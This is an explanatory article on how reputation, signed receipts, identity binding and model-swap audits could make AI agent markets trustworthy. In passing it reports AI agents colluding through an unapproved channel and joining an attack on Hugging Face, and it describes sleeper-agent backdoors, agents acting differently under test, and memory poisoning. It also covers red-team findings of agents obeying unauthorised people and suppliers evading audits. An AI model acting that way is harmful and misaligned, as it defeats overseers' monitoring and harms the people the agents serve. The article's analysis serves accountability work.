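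AgentReputation, a framework Chishti and colleagues proposed in May 2026, offers a partial answer. Each entry would record how someone checked the work. This "verification regime" covers which properties the checker assessed, by what method, and what counted as success. The entry would also include the agent, the task, the outcome, the time, a rank for the strength of the check, and a field for later disputes, reversals or penalties.

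For software, Chishti and colleagues rank automated code inspection lowest, running tests higher, and expert review that actively looks for failures highest. A similar ranking for the manual might go from a spell-check to a comparison by a second agent to a Polish-speaking technician building the wardrobe from the instructions.

AgentReputation gives the example of a client with $10 million at stake who needs a security audit. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs and passed ten security checks by automated scanners. Another has completed only 50 debugging jobs, but experts have reviewed 30 of its security audits and approved 85 per cent of them. AgentReputation keeps separate records for different kinds of work and gives expert reviews more weight, so it favours the second agent.

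Chishti and colleagues propose the framework but report no test of it. They rank expert review above automated tests but don't say how many passed tests are worth one expert's approval. Experts also disagree, and some might approve a friend's bad work. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers at random and tracking each one's reliability over time.

Good reviews also cost money. Suppose a technician charges $100 to check a $200 manual. Checking every job would add 50% to the price, while checking one in ten at random would add an average of $10 per job. But a seller that earns an extra $120 by sending gibberish would then be caught only one time in ten, assuming customers don't notice the problem themselves. To deter this, getting caught would have to cost the seller more than $1,200, which is the profit from 15 honest jobs at $80 each. Random checks are therefore a cheap deterrent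 only where sellers have a lot of future business to lose.

### Credentials and draft standards

Few buyers will want to read 300 receipts. A reviewer could read them once and sign a statement that, for example, agent 731 passed expert review on 290 of 300 jobs. The reviewer would issue it as a verifiable credential, a standard format for signed statements from the World Wide Web Consortium. The agent could show the credential to any buyer, whose software would check the signature without contacting the reviewer.

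The buyer then has to trust whoever issued the credential. Figuera describes Agent Receipts, a specification by Otto Jongerius that uses this format for individual actions. The platform running the agent signs these receipts, so the buyer has to trust the platform. A seller can also show a good credential and withhold a bad one. The buyer can look for omissions if the credential states which receipts it covers, such as 1 to 300, and the log's root at the time.

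Several people have submitted proposals for agents' records to the IETF as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit a draft, so its existence doesn't mean that the IETF supports it, and each draft is valid for at most six months. Many of the proposals overlap. Sahu (2026), in *Agent Action Receipts*, concedes that chaining records, signing them and checking them offline are not new, and lists earlier overlapping drafts, including one for an agent audit trail.

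The drafts differ mainly in what they record and who keeps the records. *Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) covers decisions about whether to grant a machine access. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) covers agents' actions and builds on SCITT, the IETF's general design for public logs of signed statements. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) also uses SCITT, partly because SCITT guards against split views, and proposes that an independent custodian hold the records.

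An IETF working group also has a draft, known as AIMS, which has more standing than an individual's proposal. Zhao reports that AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records. However, its seven minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the requirement without showing whom the agent wrote to.

### When one side refuses to sign

If a receipt needs two signatures, either side can block it. A seller that ruins a manual has an incentive not to sign a record of the failure. In xkumakichi's format, the seller must sign every receipt, but the customer may decline. If an unhappy customer declines, the receipt contains only the seller's claim of success, which xkumakichi says readers should trust less. If the seller never issues a receipt, readers have no record of the job.

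Defenders reply that the record should begin before anyone knows how the job will turn out. In Nelson's (2026) *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, the user signs a statement of what the agent may do and publishes it to a log before the agent starts. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), which is about proving how researchers obtained their results, gives a more general rule that no important action should take effect until the log contains an entry for it.

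For the manual, both agents could sign an opening receipt before the seller gets the English text. If no closing receipt follows by the deadline, anyone can see that job 17 was opened but never closed. The seller has to sign the opening receipt, or a competitor could damage the seller's record by placing orders the seller never accepted. An unclosed job doesn't show who was at fault, since the seller may have failed or the buyer may be withholding its signature to get a discount. Still, a seller with 30 unclosed jobs out of 100 would need to explain why.

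The two sides can also agree from the start not to log the job, perhaps for a lower price. Zhao's argument also applies here, because the log looks the same whether or not the job took place. An escrow service or payment company could expose the omission if it kept its own list of jobs, but only for jobs paid through it.

### Authentic receipts for staged jobs

A seller can build a false reputation without forging anything. Suppose a friend of the seller, agent 731, orders translations of forty short, easy manuals. The seller translates them properly, both sides sign, the log accepts the receipts, the hardware reports that the right software is running, and an expert approves the Polish. Every fact in the record is true, but the furniture maker would wrongly think that forty independent customers had chosen this seller for ordinary work.

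The designers of these systems admit the problem. According to xkumakichi, a second signature doesn't prevent collusion, and two signatures from the same operator don't count as two independent observers. The draft recommends counting how many different customers contributed to a score, although a seller can create customers as easily as it creates keys.

Figuera proposes checking for receipts from other services involved in a job. A real job often involves several, such as a payment company, a file host and a model provider, and each could issue its own receipt. A job that only the buyer and seller recorded deserves suspicion. Figuera presents this check as an extra layer of defence rather than a guarantee, since services can collude too.

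Evidence makes some frauds harder. A fake five-star rating takes one message, while a staged job that passes expert review takes real work and a reviewer's time. Buyers can make such fraud harder still by giving little weight to easy jobs.

Reid and colleagues recommend signed records because, in their view, a signature commits the signer to the accuracy of the record, even though it doesn't prove that the action happened. If the translation seller and its friend signed for work that never took place, a cheated customer would have written evidence against them. That evidence is useful only if the customer can find out who they are.

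## The case for tying every agent to an accountable person or company

An operator can delete an agent and start an identical copy under a new key within seconds, but the person or company that took the customers' money can't start again so easily. Supporters of identity binding therefore want to tie each agent to a legally accountable person or company, which would bear the consequences of the agent's bad work even if the agent were deleted.

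In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare treating an agent as responsible for its own actions, which would require the law to recognise it as a person, with treating it as a tool of the human or organisation it acts for. They think only the tool model is workable for now, because AI has no legal standing and existing law already attributes an agent's acts to its principal. The tool model also makes refunds more likely. If a translation agent ruins a $200 manual translation, the customer can't recover the money from the agent, which owns nothing, but probably can from the company behind it.

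### Checking an identity and linking it to an agent

Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity, for example by checking a passport or a company's registration, and then linking that identity to an agent, one of its instances or its actions. For agent 731, a registrar might look up the translation firm in the company register and sign a statement that the firm is responsible for the agent's key.

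Chan and colleagues expect buyers to be more willing to trade if they know whom to pursue when something goes wrong, much as passengers are more willing to ride with a stranger whom the ride company has checked. Tying an agent to a particular firm would also give a court evidence that the agent made a contract on that firm's behalf.

Identifying the firm behind an agent doesn't settle who is liable, because the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer might all bear some responsibility. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The law of agency gives courts a starting point, but it was written for human agents, and courts will have to decide how it applies when software exceeds its instructions.

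Many organisations would also struggle to make the link. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. When agents share a key, a signature can't show which of them acted.

### One credential per person

Tying agents to people or companies does little to stop fake endorsements if one person can register under ten names. Reid and colleagues therefore want each human to hold at most one root credential, and all of that person's agents to derive their credentials from it. They also want every agent's link to its principal to be visible, so that others can tell when several agents share a principal.

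Their example is an agent that endorses itself through extra identities. Without the controls, its invented praise outweighs any warning from a real customer. The controls allow the reputation system to trace the endorsements to one principal and disregard them.

If 40 fake customers praise a seller and two real ones complain, the seller scores 41/44, or 93 per cent, under the simple Beta rule, (g + 1)/(n + 2). Without the 40 fakes, the score falls to 1/4, or 25 per cent. If the seller then drops the agent and lists a new one, buyers can still find the complaints because both agents have the same principal. The controls don't help when two separate firms praise each other, because the endorsements lead back to different principals.

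Somebody would have to issue the root credentials. Websites that limit people to one account rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and Reid and colleagues note that these checks are hard to scale. Agent platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to others, and a person who runs an agent on a home computer has no issuer. Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but no such body has taken on the job.

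### Accountability without a public name

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's name and disclose it only in specified circumstances, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Buyers would see a pseudonym, and a cheated buyer could ask the intermediary for the name behind it.

Other designs hide the link even from the issuer. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely, and proposed identifiers that each person could get only once. The identifiers relied on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented. The issuer in effect signs the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a document inside that the issuer never sees.

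To see how this works with tiny numbers, suppose the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every result below is the remainder after division by 33.

1. A self-employed translator picks 9 as an identifier for her agent and 2 as a secret mask. She cubes the mask to get 8, multiplies that by 9 to get 72, and sends the issuer the remainder, 6.
2. The issuer checks her passport and confirms that she hasn't had an identifier before. It raises 6 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 30.
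3. She divides 30 by her mask and gets 15, which is the issuer's signature on 9.
4. A buyer cubes 15 to get 3,375. The remainder is 9, so the signature is valid.

The issuer knows that the translator has an identifier but can't tell which one, because a different identifier with a different mask would also have produced 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

An issuer can keep a separate list and signing key for each market, so the translator gets one identifier for translation and another for bookkeeping. She can't escape a bad record within either market, and an observer can't connect the two identifiers without other information.

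Proof-of-personhood credentials can achieve the same result with a single visit to the issuer. These credentials show that a real person stands behind an agent without showing which person. In one design, the issuer certifies a secret number that stays on the translator's device. To enter a market, her software hashes the secret with the market's name and uses the result as her pseudonym. The same inputs always give the same hash, so she has only one pseudonym in the translation market and an unrelated one in the bookkeeping market. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the pseudonym came from a certified secret, without revealing the secret.

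| Arrangement | What buyers see | Who can find the principal | What a cheated buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public binding | A legal name | Anyone | Sue, and leave a review under that name |
| Name held by an intermediary | A pseudonym | The intermediary | Request the name, and leave a review |
| Blind-signed identifier or personhood credential | A pseudonym fixed within one market | Nobody, unless the principal reveals it | Leave a review that the principal can't escape in that market |

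If people use a separate pseudonym for each market, somebody must also decide how broad a market is. A translator who does bad work on manuals can start afresh with leaflets if the two count as separate markets. But if all commerce counts as one market, the pseudonym can be used to track everything its holder buys and sells.

Lin and colleagues' system, BAID, shows how hard it is to make users accountable while protecting their privacy. An approved institution checks the user's identity, and the user then proves on a blockchain that the check took place without publishing a name. Each agent's public entry points to its user's entry. This exposes fake endorsers, but it also lets anyone follow an unnamed user's agents from one market to another. BAID identifies an agent by a fingerprint of its program, so updating the program produces a new identifier. A long-lived record would therefore have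 to attach to the user's entry, which stays the same.

### "Know your agent" checks

Banks must verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and several companies now sell similar checks for software. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, uses its title to describe two measures that work together. A service checks any evidence of who runs an agent and what its user has allowed, and keeps a record. It also limits risky actions, for instance with a spending cap, a fresh request for the user's approval or a way to undo the action.

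The limits matter because some agents won't identify themselves. Loosemore points out that an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. A seller can reject unsigned requests that arrive through a channel for agents, but it can't demand a signature from an agent it hasn't detected.

New protocols cover parts of this process. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes the company Proof's x401 protocol, which lets an online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent's actions. It also describes the Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, its governing law and how disputes will be settled. The American Arbitration Association is introducing that protocol with a coalition that includes Google and IBM.

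A cheap way to settle disputes may matter as much as knowing who is responsible. The furniture maker could identify the translation firm and still decide that a $200 manual isn't worth a lawsuit in another country. For small jobs, the threat of a lasting bad review probably deters the firm more than the threat of a lawsuit.

### What governments and standards bodies have done

China's market regulator released a standard for connecting agents in June 2026, aiming for a "closed-loop system" for managing their identities, according to News' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026). Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, describe seven guiding standards, including one for identity codes and another for identity management. At a meeting in Beijing, officials gave more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries.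 A traceable code should help investigators find whoever registered an agent, but it would expose fake endorsers only if reputation systems also had data on which codes belong to the same company.

Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that his country would be the first to give agents official digital identities, which he called AI personal identification codes (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). Within months, Anni Lehari, who leads the government's project, said that agents would not get personal codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic. She says the important thing is being able to link an agent to the person it acts for, who stays responsible (ERR News, *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*). The project has €1 million and runs until the end of 2028.

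*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account of the public discussion, describes one possible design in which each person would get a single machine identity, held in a separate register, and could use it for many agents. Permissions attached to the identity would define what those agents may do. This resembles Reid and colleagues' root credential. However, Estonian banks, pharmacies and state registries already file records under one personal number, so a machine identity built the same way would make it easy to connect a person's dealings in different markets.

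US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) said the bill would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The bill concerns agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, so a purchase between two companies' agents would mostly fall outside it.

The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), shows how a penalty could reach the principal or operator. Providers would have to register before their agents could use the platforms' special interfaces. A pattern of violations by any one agent would count against its provider, even if the provider deleted that agent, and the FTC could then remove the provider from the register.

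Under the draft, the FTC could also recognise private certification bodies, provided that no single agent provider or large platform supplied most of their revenue. That condition may not keep certifiers honest, because one with hundreds of small clients would meet it and still have a reason to please them. Chan and colleagues note that TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and that one researcher found certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

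Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, has called for a common identity system that would cover AI agents. He said the government had no unified system across agencies and planned to start testing tools in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

International work is at an earlier stage. In July the ITU (2026), the UN's agency for digital technologies, announced a group that will draft common terms, designs and security criteria for agents' identities. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* explains that the group can't issue binding standards and passes its drafts to other bodies.

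According to the same article, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer said in November 2026 that existing government systems were strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. No one has yet built systems to confirm that an agent has authority for a specific action. The weakness in proving who may represent a company is a serious problem for agent markets, because many of the principals will be companies.

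### Rented and stolen credentials

A fraudster who can get only one credential can rent someone else's. Suppose a student rents out his unused translation identifier for $50. A fraudster who uses it to take $200 from each of twenty buyers clears $3,950, and the student doesn't care about the bad reviews because he will never sell translations.

Supporters of binding can reply that the student would charge far more to rent out his name if he might owe the buyers $4,000. That holds only if somebody can find him, which an intermediary that holds names could do but an issuer that signs blindly could not. Blind signing therefore protects honest users best, but it also makes people who rent out their names hardest to find.

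Stolen credentials call for different defences. The World Bank advises giving agents their own time-limited credentials and never letting them use a citizen's login, so that a thief gains less access and can use it only briefly. Cancelling a stolen credential before it expires is harder because, as Reid and colleagues note, without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid. Frequent expiry avoids this problem but doesn't suit agents that run for long periods.

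A replacement also has to inherit the old record. Otherwise a dishonest seller could report its identifier stolen whenever the reviews turned bad.

### Shell companies

Someone who can't get a second passport can still register a second company. If registration costs $300, a fraudster who makes $4,000 under each company name can keep registering new companies.

The usual reply is to identify the people who control the company. Reid and colleagues' root credential belongs to a human for this reason, so a bad record could follow someone who controlled a closed company to their next company. This depends on the company checks that Eichholtzer rated weak, since proof of who may represent a company often rests on administrative records alone. A fraudster could also pay a stranger to pose as the director, which is another form of credential rental. For a large company with thousands of shareholders,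 it isn't obvious whose credential should count.

Tying an agent to a person or company would still mean that resetting its record, which is otherwise free, requires paying for a new company and perhaps a director. That expense may discourage someone who cheats on $200 manuals, but not someone who steals millions.

### Surveillance

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could connect a person's agents across different parts of life. An agent's instructions can reveal much more than a list of visited websites. Her example is someone who asks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that binding won't suit every use of agents.

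Flanagan also partly answers this by noting that an agent can prove its authority without naming the person who gave it. An airline needs to know that the agent may spend $300, but it doesn't need to know whose agent it is until somebody has to board. Using a different pseudonym in each market would similarly let an agent build a reputation without naming that person. But pseudonyms hide only the identifier, so two markets could still match customers by delivery address or payment account.

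### People without papers

If issuers demand a passport, people without one can't get a credential, so a refugee who is a skilled translator might be shut out of the market. The World Bank recommends keeping a non-digital route to public services for people who can't or don't want to use agents. That helps someone who needs a benefit payment but doesn't help the translator find buyers.

A market could accept other evidence, such as a statement from an employer or a refugee organisation. It could also let unbound agents take small jobs, or ask them for a deposit in place of a legal identity. Fraudsters could exploit each exception, so the market would have to limit how much money an unbound agent could handle. A deposit would also exclude some of the people it was meant to help, because many refugees have little money to lock up.

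### One principal with thousands of agents

A single record for all of a principal's agents can hide a bad one. Suppose a company runs 1,000 translation agents, each with 100 finished jobs. If 999 of them succeed 98 per cent of the time and one succeeds only half the time, the company's overall rate is still 97.95 per cent. A buyer would learn almost nothing about the bad agent from that figure.

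The system should keep records for both the agent and the company, using the agent's to predict behaviour and the company's to deter misconduct. In a related proposal, Chan and colleagues suggest that a helper agent's identifier should point back to the agent that created it. The system also needs a rule for how much one agent's failure affects the scores of the company's other agents. If one bad job lowered the scores of all 1,000 agents equally, a competitor could do great damage with a single false complaint.

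A company may also be unable to control its agents, even if it has a lot to lose. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unapproved message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. William Zhang of the World Bank compares the problem to a party for teenagers, where checking names at the door doesn't prevent trouble inside. He wants operators to monitor what agents do, individually and as a group, and to be able to suspend them.

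## The case that language-model agents are too changeable to carry a reputation

Tying an agent to a company establishes who is responsible for it, but the company can still change the software. By next week, agent 731, the translation seller, could be running a different model with new instructions and an empty memory, while keeping its key and 300 reviews. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (*Dissociative Identity*, 2026) argue that agents built on language models change too easily for reputation to work at all.

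The title of Hu and colleagues' paper refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with the disorder, because the score belongs to a name and a different character may act under that name tomorrow. They note that courts have never settled who is responsible for what a person with the disorder does, even though that person keeps the same body.

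### What the argument says reputation needs

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. An agent acts, others judge its actions, their judgements build its reputation, and the reputation affects what work it gets next. That work produces new behaviour to judge.

They list eight conditions for this loop. The seller must remain the same party, behave roughly as it did before, and meet others repeatedly. Both the seller and its community must remember earlier dealings, and outsiders must be able to observe the seller's behaviour. A bad reputation must hurt the seller, a new identity must cost something, and onlookers must learn from what happens to others. They think human sellers meet these conditions because each has a single body that persists, feels losses and can't be copied.

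An agent consists of parts such as a model, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the agent's name. Its behaviour depends heavily on its written instructions. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. The model's weights stay fixed while it works, so a bad review does not change them, and the operator can erase any memory the agent keeps in outside files. A copy of the agent also costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original.

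### The four failures

Hu and colleagues say that agents lack identifiability. A registry records what they call the container, such as a key, a wallet or a web address, but an agent's behaviour depends on its configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory inside the container. Supporters of agent identifiers have compared these identifiers to aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues reply that an aircraft is physically stable and needs recertification after a modification, while an operator can change an agent without telling anyone.

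This gap allows "config-swap laundering", in which an operator earns a good reputation with one configuration and then uses it to sell the work of a different configuration. An operator can also discard a damaged reputation, or clone a trusted agent and let the clone benefit from the resemblance.

An agent's past behaviour doesn't reliably predict its future behaviour, because agents drift and model providers update their products without resetting anyone's reputation. Agents may also behave differently during tests. Hu and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. They conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading, not just imprecise.

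A score loses credibility once operators make a high score their goal. An agent could complete thousands of small jobs honestly within hours and then cheat on a large one. Hu and colleagues also worry that buyers may trust highly rated agents with more important tasks, and that people may blame the score for a failure when they should blame the operator.

They use "rehabilitability" to mean that a penalty can reform whoever receives it. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context (the text the model is currently processing) that the agent has been punished for misconduct. The agent may produce an apology and a promise to improve, but any effect of the punishment disappears when the operator clears the context. Deleting the agent also achieves little, because an identical one can start seconds later.

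Hu and colleagues accept that punishing the company behind an agent works for today's services, whose operators are identifiable. It works less well when agents hire other agents, which hire more, because the person at the top may take the blame for events they could neither understand nor control. It doesn't work at all for an agent without a principal, such as an abandoned one that keeps running or one that earns enough to pay for its own computing. They expect more agents of both kinds.

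### Rules before the act

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with rules, which they call harnesses, that take effect before an agent can do harm. "Agents should not be trusted—they should be watched," they write. They propose three mechanisms. The first would use cryptography to bind an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. The second would use monitoring software to compare the agent's actions with its declared behaviour as it worked. The third would have the protocol restrict, quarantine or stop the agent if its actions didn't match that behaviour, without waiting for a review.

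Such rules could protect the furniture maker from some kinds of harm. A payment protocol could stop the purchasing agent from spending more than $400, and a file server could be set to send the seller only the manual. These limits would work the first time the two agents met, before either had a record.

However, no protocol can guarantee a good Polish translation. Harnesses suit misconduct that somebody can define precisely, such as opening a forbidden file. Software can't block a bad translation unless it can recognise one, and a buyer with software that could do so would have little need for a reputation system. Buyers still need evidence of quality, and much of that evidence comes from earlier jobs.

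The furniture maker would also have to decide whose monitoring to trust. It would probably look at how often each monitoring company had missed a violation or stopped an innocent agent, which amounts to checking the company's reputation.

### How the seller behind a key can change

An operator can cause many of the changes that worry Hu and colleagues, but so can other people, and sometimes the agent itself.

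| Change | Who can cause it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The operator, or the company that hosts the model | A cheaper model starts translating the manuals |
| New instructions | The operator | The agent stops proofreading its work |
| Altered memory or tools | The operator, a customer, an attacker or the agent | A customer's message puts a wrong term in the agent's glossary |
| Copying | Anyone with the files | Five hundred copies work under one key |
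| Delegation | The agent or its operator | Agent 731 passes the manual to a cheaper seller |
| Key theft | A thief | The thief takes orders as agent 731 |
| Sale | The operator | A stranger buys the key and its 300 reviews |

Memory is especially vulnerable to tampering. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and file storage in a test environment, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's persona, instructions and memories in text files. Each agent could edit all of its files, so a conversation could change how it behaved later. The eleven cases in the paper include an impersonated owner, agents that obeyed people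 who had no authority over them, and a partial takeover of a system. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

Copying an agent or stealing its key can make its record misleading without changing the original software. Otsuka and colleagues point out that many copies of one model can run at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one copy without tying the model to particular hardware. If 500 copies share a key, they share one record, which becomes a less reliable guide to each copy's behaviour as the copies learn from different customers. A thief with a stolen key may run different software, so the old record is no guide to the thief's work.

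Delegation also hides the seller, because a coordinating program may divide a manual among several specialised agents, each with its own model, under one name. If agent 731 always uses the same specialists, its record still describes the service that customers receive, but if it picks the cheapest subcontractor each morning, customers are relying on its ability to choose and check subcontractors. Buyers could tell these cases apart if receipts named the subcontractors.

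### Buying a good name

Whoever buys an agent's ERC-8004 token also gets the agent's reviews, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes other token standards that would make such sales easier. ERC-7662 turns an agent into a token that its owner can list on existing marketplaces, and ERC-7857 can attach encrypted private data, such as the model's weights. A sale could therefore include the agent's software as well as its name, but it doesn't have to.

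*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) presents an economic model of firms whose only asset is a name, which carries their reputation. Customers can't see when a name changes hands. Tadelis proved that firms in this model always trade names. He also proved that the model has no equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by acting differently) where only good firms buy good names.

If only good translators bought good names, customers would pay high prices to anyone with a good name, so a bad translator would profit from buying one too. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), Tadelis found that better firms therefore couldn't use the market for names to set themselves apart, though the price of a name still rose after a success and fell after a failure.

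An operator who plans to retire next month has few future customers to lose, but a careless final job would lower the price it could get for its key. A market in keys therefore gives the current owner a reason to behave well until the sale, though it also makes the record a worse guide to who will do the next job.

Letting customers see when a name is sold may help. Deb (2012) found in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* that names can still be traded under this condition. Customers keep trusting a good name after it changes owners, and competent firms can separate themselves from the rest.

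Transfers of agent tokens on a blockchain are public, like the trades in Deb's model. An operator can keep a transfer private, as in Tadelis's model, by handing over the secret key instead. This is risky for the purchaser, who can't know whether the seller kept a copy. Selling the whole company avoids that risk, and the registry would show no change. Buyers who care who owns an agent would have to check the company register as well as the blockchain.

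### Separate records for the operator, the model and the configuration

Much of the argument in *Dissociative Identity* assumes that a record describes a single agent that must stay the same. A market that keeps separate records for an agent and its company could also split the agent's record into one for the model and one for the configuration. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model, which a hash of its weights can identify, from a configured agent, which a hash of its instructions can help identify. Each receipt could name the operator, the model and the configuration, and software could score each one.

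Suppose agent 731's operator adopts a new model and rewrites the instructions. The new configuration has no completed jobs, but the furniture maker still has useful evidence about it. The operator has completed 300 jobs, which show how often it delivers good work and perhaps whether it corrects its mistakes. Other sellers may have completed 4,000 jobs with the same model, which would show how well the model handles Polish manuals.

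Separate records also make copying less of a problem. If a rival runs an exact copy of agent 731, the configuration's record should apply to the copy, because the same software should translate equally well. The operator's record should not carry over, because a different company will receive the money and deal with complaints. A clone made by imitating an agent's answers only approximates the agent, so it shouldn't inherit either record.

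Each receipt needs a version hash, a fingerprint of the configuration that did the job, to keep the records apart. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a system in which a change of model cancels earlier evidence and forces a new check. This is meant to catch agents that customers say "got worse overnight". Evidence also expires after a set time, in case a change goes unreported.

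Designers still have to decide what belongs in the hash. Correcting a typo in the instructions changes the hash but probably not the translations. If the hash covers memory, an agent that adds notes to its memory after every job becomes a new version each time. Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it unsolved. A partial solution is to hash the model, instructions, tools and memory separately, so buyers can see which part changed.

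A more serious difficulty is that the seller supplies the hash and could keep reporting the old one after changing the model. Remote attestation would expose this if the model runs on the seller's own machine, but not if the seller rents a model that runs on another company's servers. The seller may know only the rented model's name, and if the company changes the model but keeps the name, the seller will unknowingly report the wrong version.

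### Testing whether the advertised model is running

Customers of unofficial model resellers have good reason to check which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resold access to well-known models without documenting where the access came from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of service and model from three of the resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The study covered an unofficial market and doesn't show how often established suppliers substitute models.

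A model swap is hard to detect if the supplier hides it carefully. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes suppliers that recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or that randomly mix answers from the genuine model and the substitute.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for the mixed case. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, so an auditor with a copy of the advertised model can calculate how likely that model would be to write each answer.

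1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and collects one answer to each.
2. For each answer, the auditor calculates z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation. An answer with a z of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the model's typical answers.
3. Honest suppliers use different settings for randomness, which shift all the answers together. The auditor adjusts for this by choosing the setting at which the 200 scores balance around zero.
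4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. In the main experiments, the test raised an alarm at more than five to eight such answers, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 suppliers they classed as honest, and no supplier's false-alarm rate exceeded 6.9 per cent. They also simulated suppliers that sent one request in ten to a different model. The test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

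The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model. For long answers from one supplier, the test caught this swap at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the older release answered a quarter of the requests. Some of these missed swaps may do little harm, because two releases that write alike may also translate alike. The test also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it if the developer keeps them private.

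More important for agents, the test flagged a supplier that openly added its own instructions to every request. It did so in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. Every translation agent has its own instructions too, so the test is better suited to an operator checking its model supplier than to a furniture maker checking a seller.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem by recording which tool a model picks when they offer it several that do the same job, such as three calendar programs. Models have consistent preferences in such choices. With 20 situations and 50 tries at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarm when it compared a model with itself. These 1,000 requests typically cost less than a dollar.

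Wang and colleagues then added hidden instructions to five models without changing the models. Their test wrongly reported a swap in one of 15 trials, compared with ten and eight for two text-based tests. They also tried to fool their own test. A substitute trained to imitate the original's choices passed in situations it had trained on but failed in new ones, so auditors should keep some situations secret. Sending only some of the requests to a substitute fooled the test more effectively. The test missed one substitution when the genuine model handled half the requests, and another when it handled 40 per cent.

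The test requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, this could be the developer's official service, but then nobody could use the test to check the official service itself.

Laboratory results may also overstate how well these methods work. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports on a simpler test that compared how different services count the pieces of text in a request. The test worked perfectly on the data its designers used to develop it, but it could assess only half the cases in data they had set aside. In the cases it could assess, it recognised only half of the related models.

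Buyers also care about a seller's instructions, which are harder to identify than its model. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) could tell which of six models was behind an agent with 98 per cent accuracy after a short conversation. They also tested whether a program could tell if two conversations came from agents with the same hidden instructions. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, the program rated the matching pair as the likelier match 77 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent when they combined 50 conversations with each agent.

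This method could show a market that a seller's instructions have changed, or that a suspicious newcomer behaves just like a seller that recently disappeared. A match would be better grounds for an investigation than for an automatic penalty, because in a market of 10,000 agents, even a 1 per cent false-match rate would wrongly link each newcomer to about 100 sellers.

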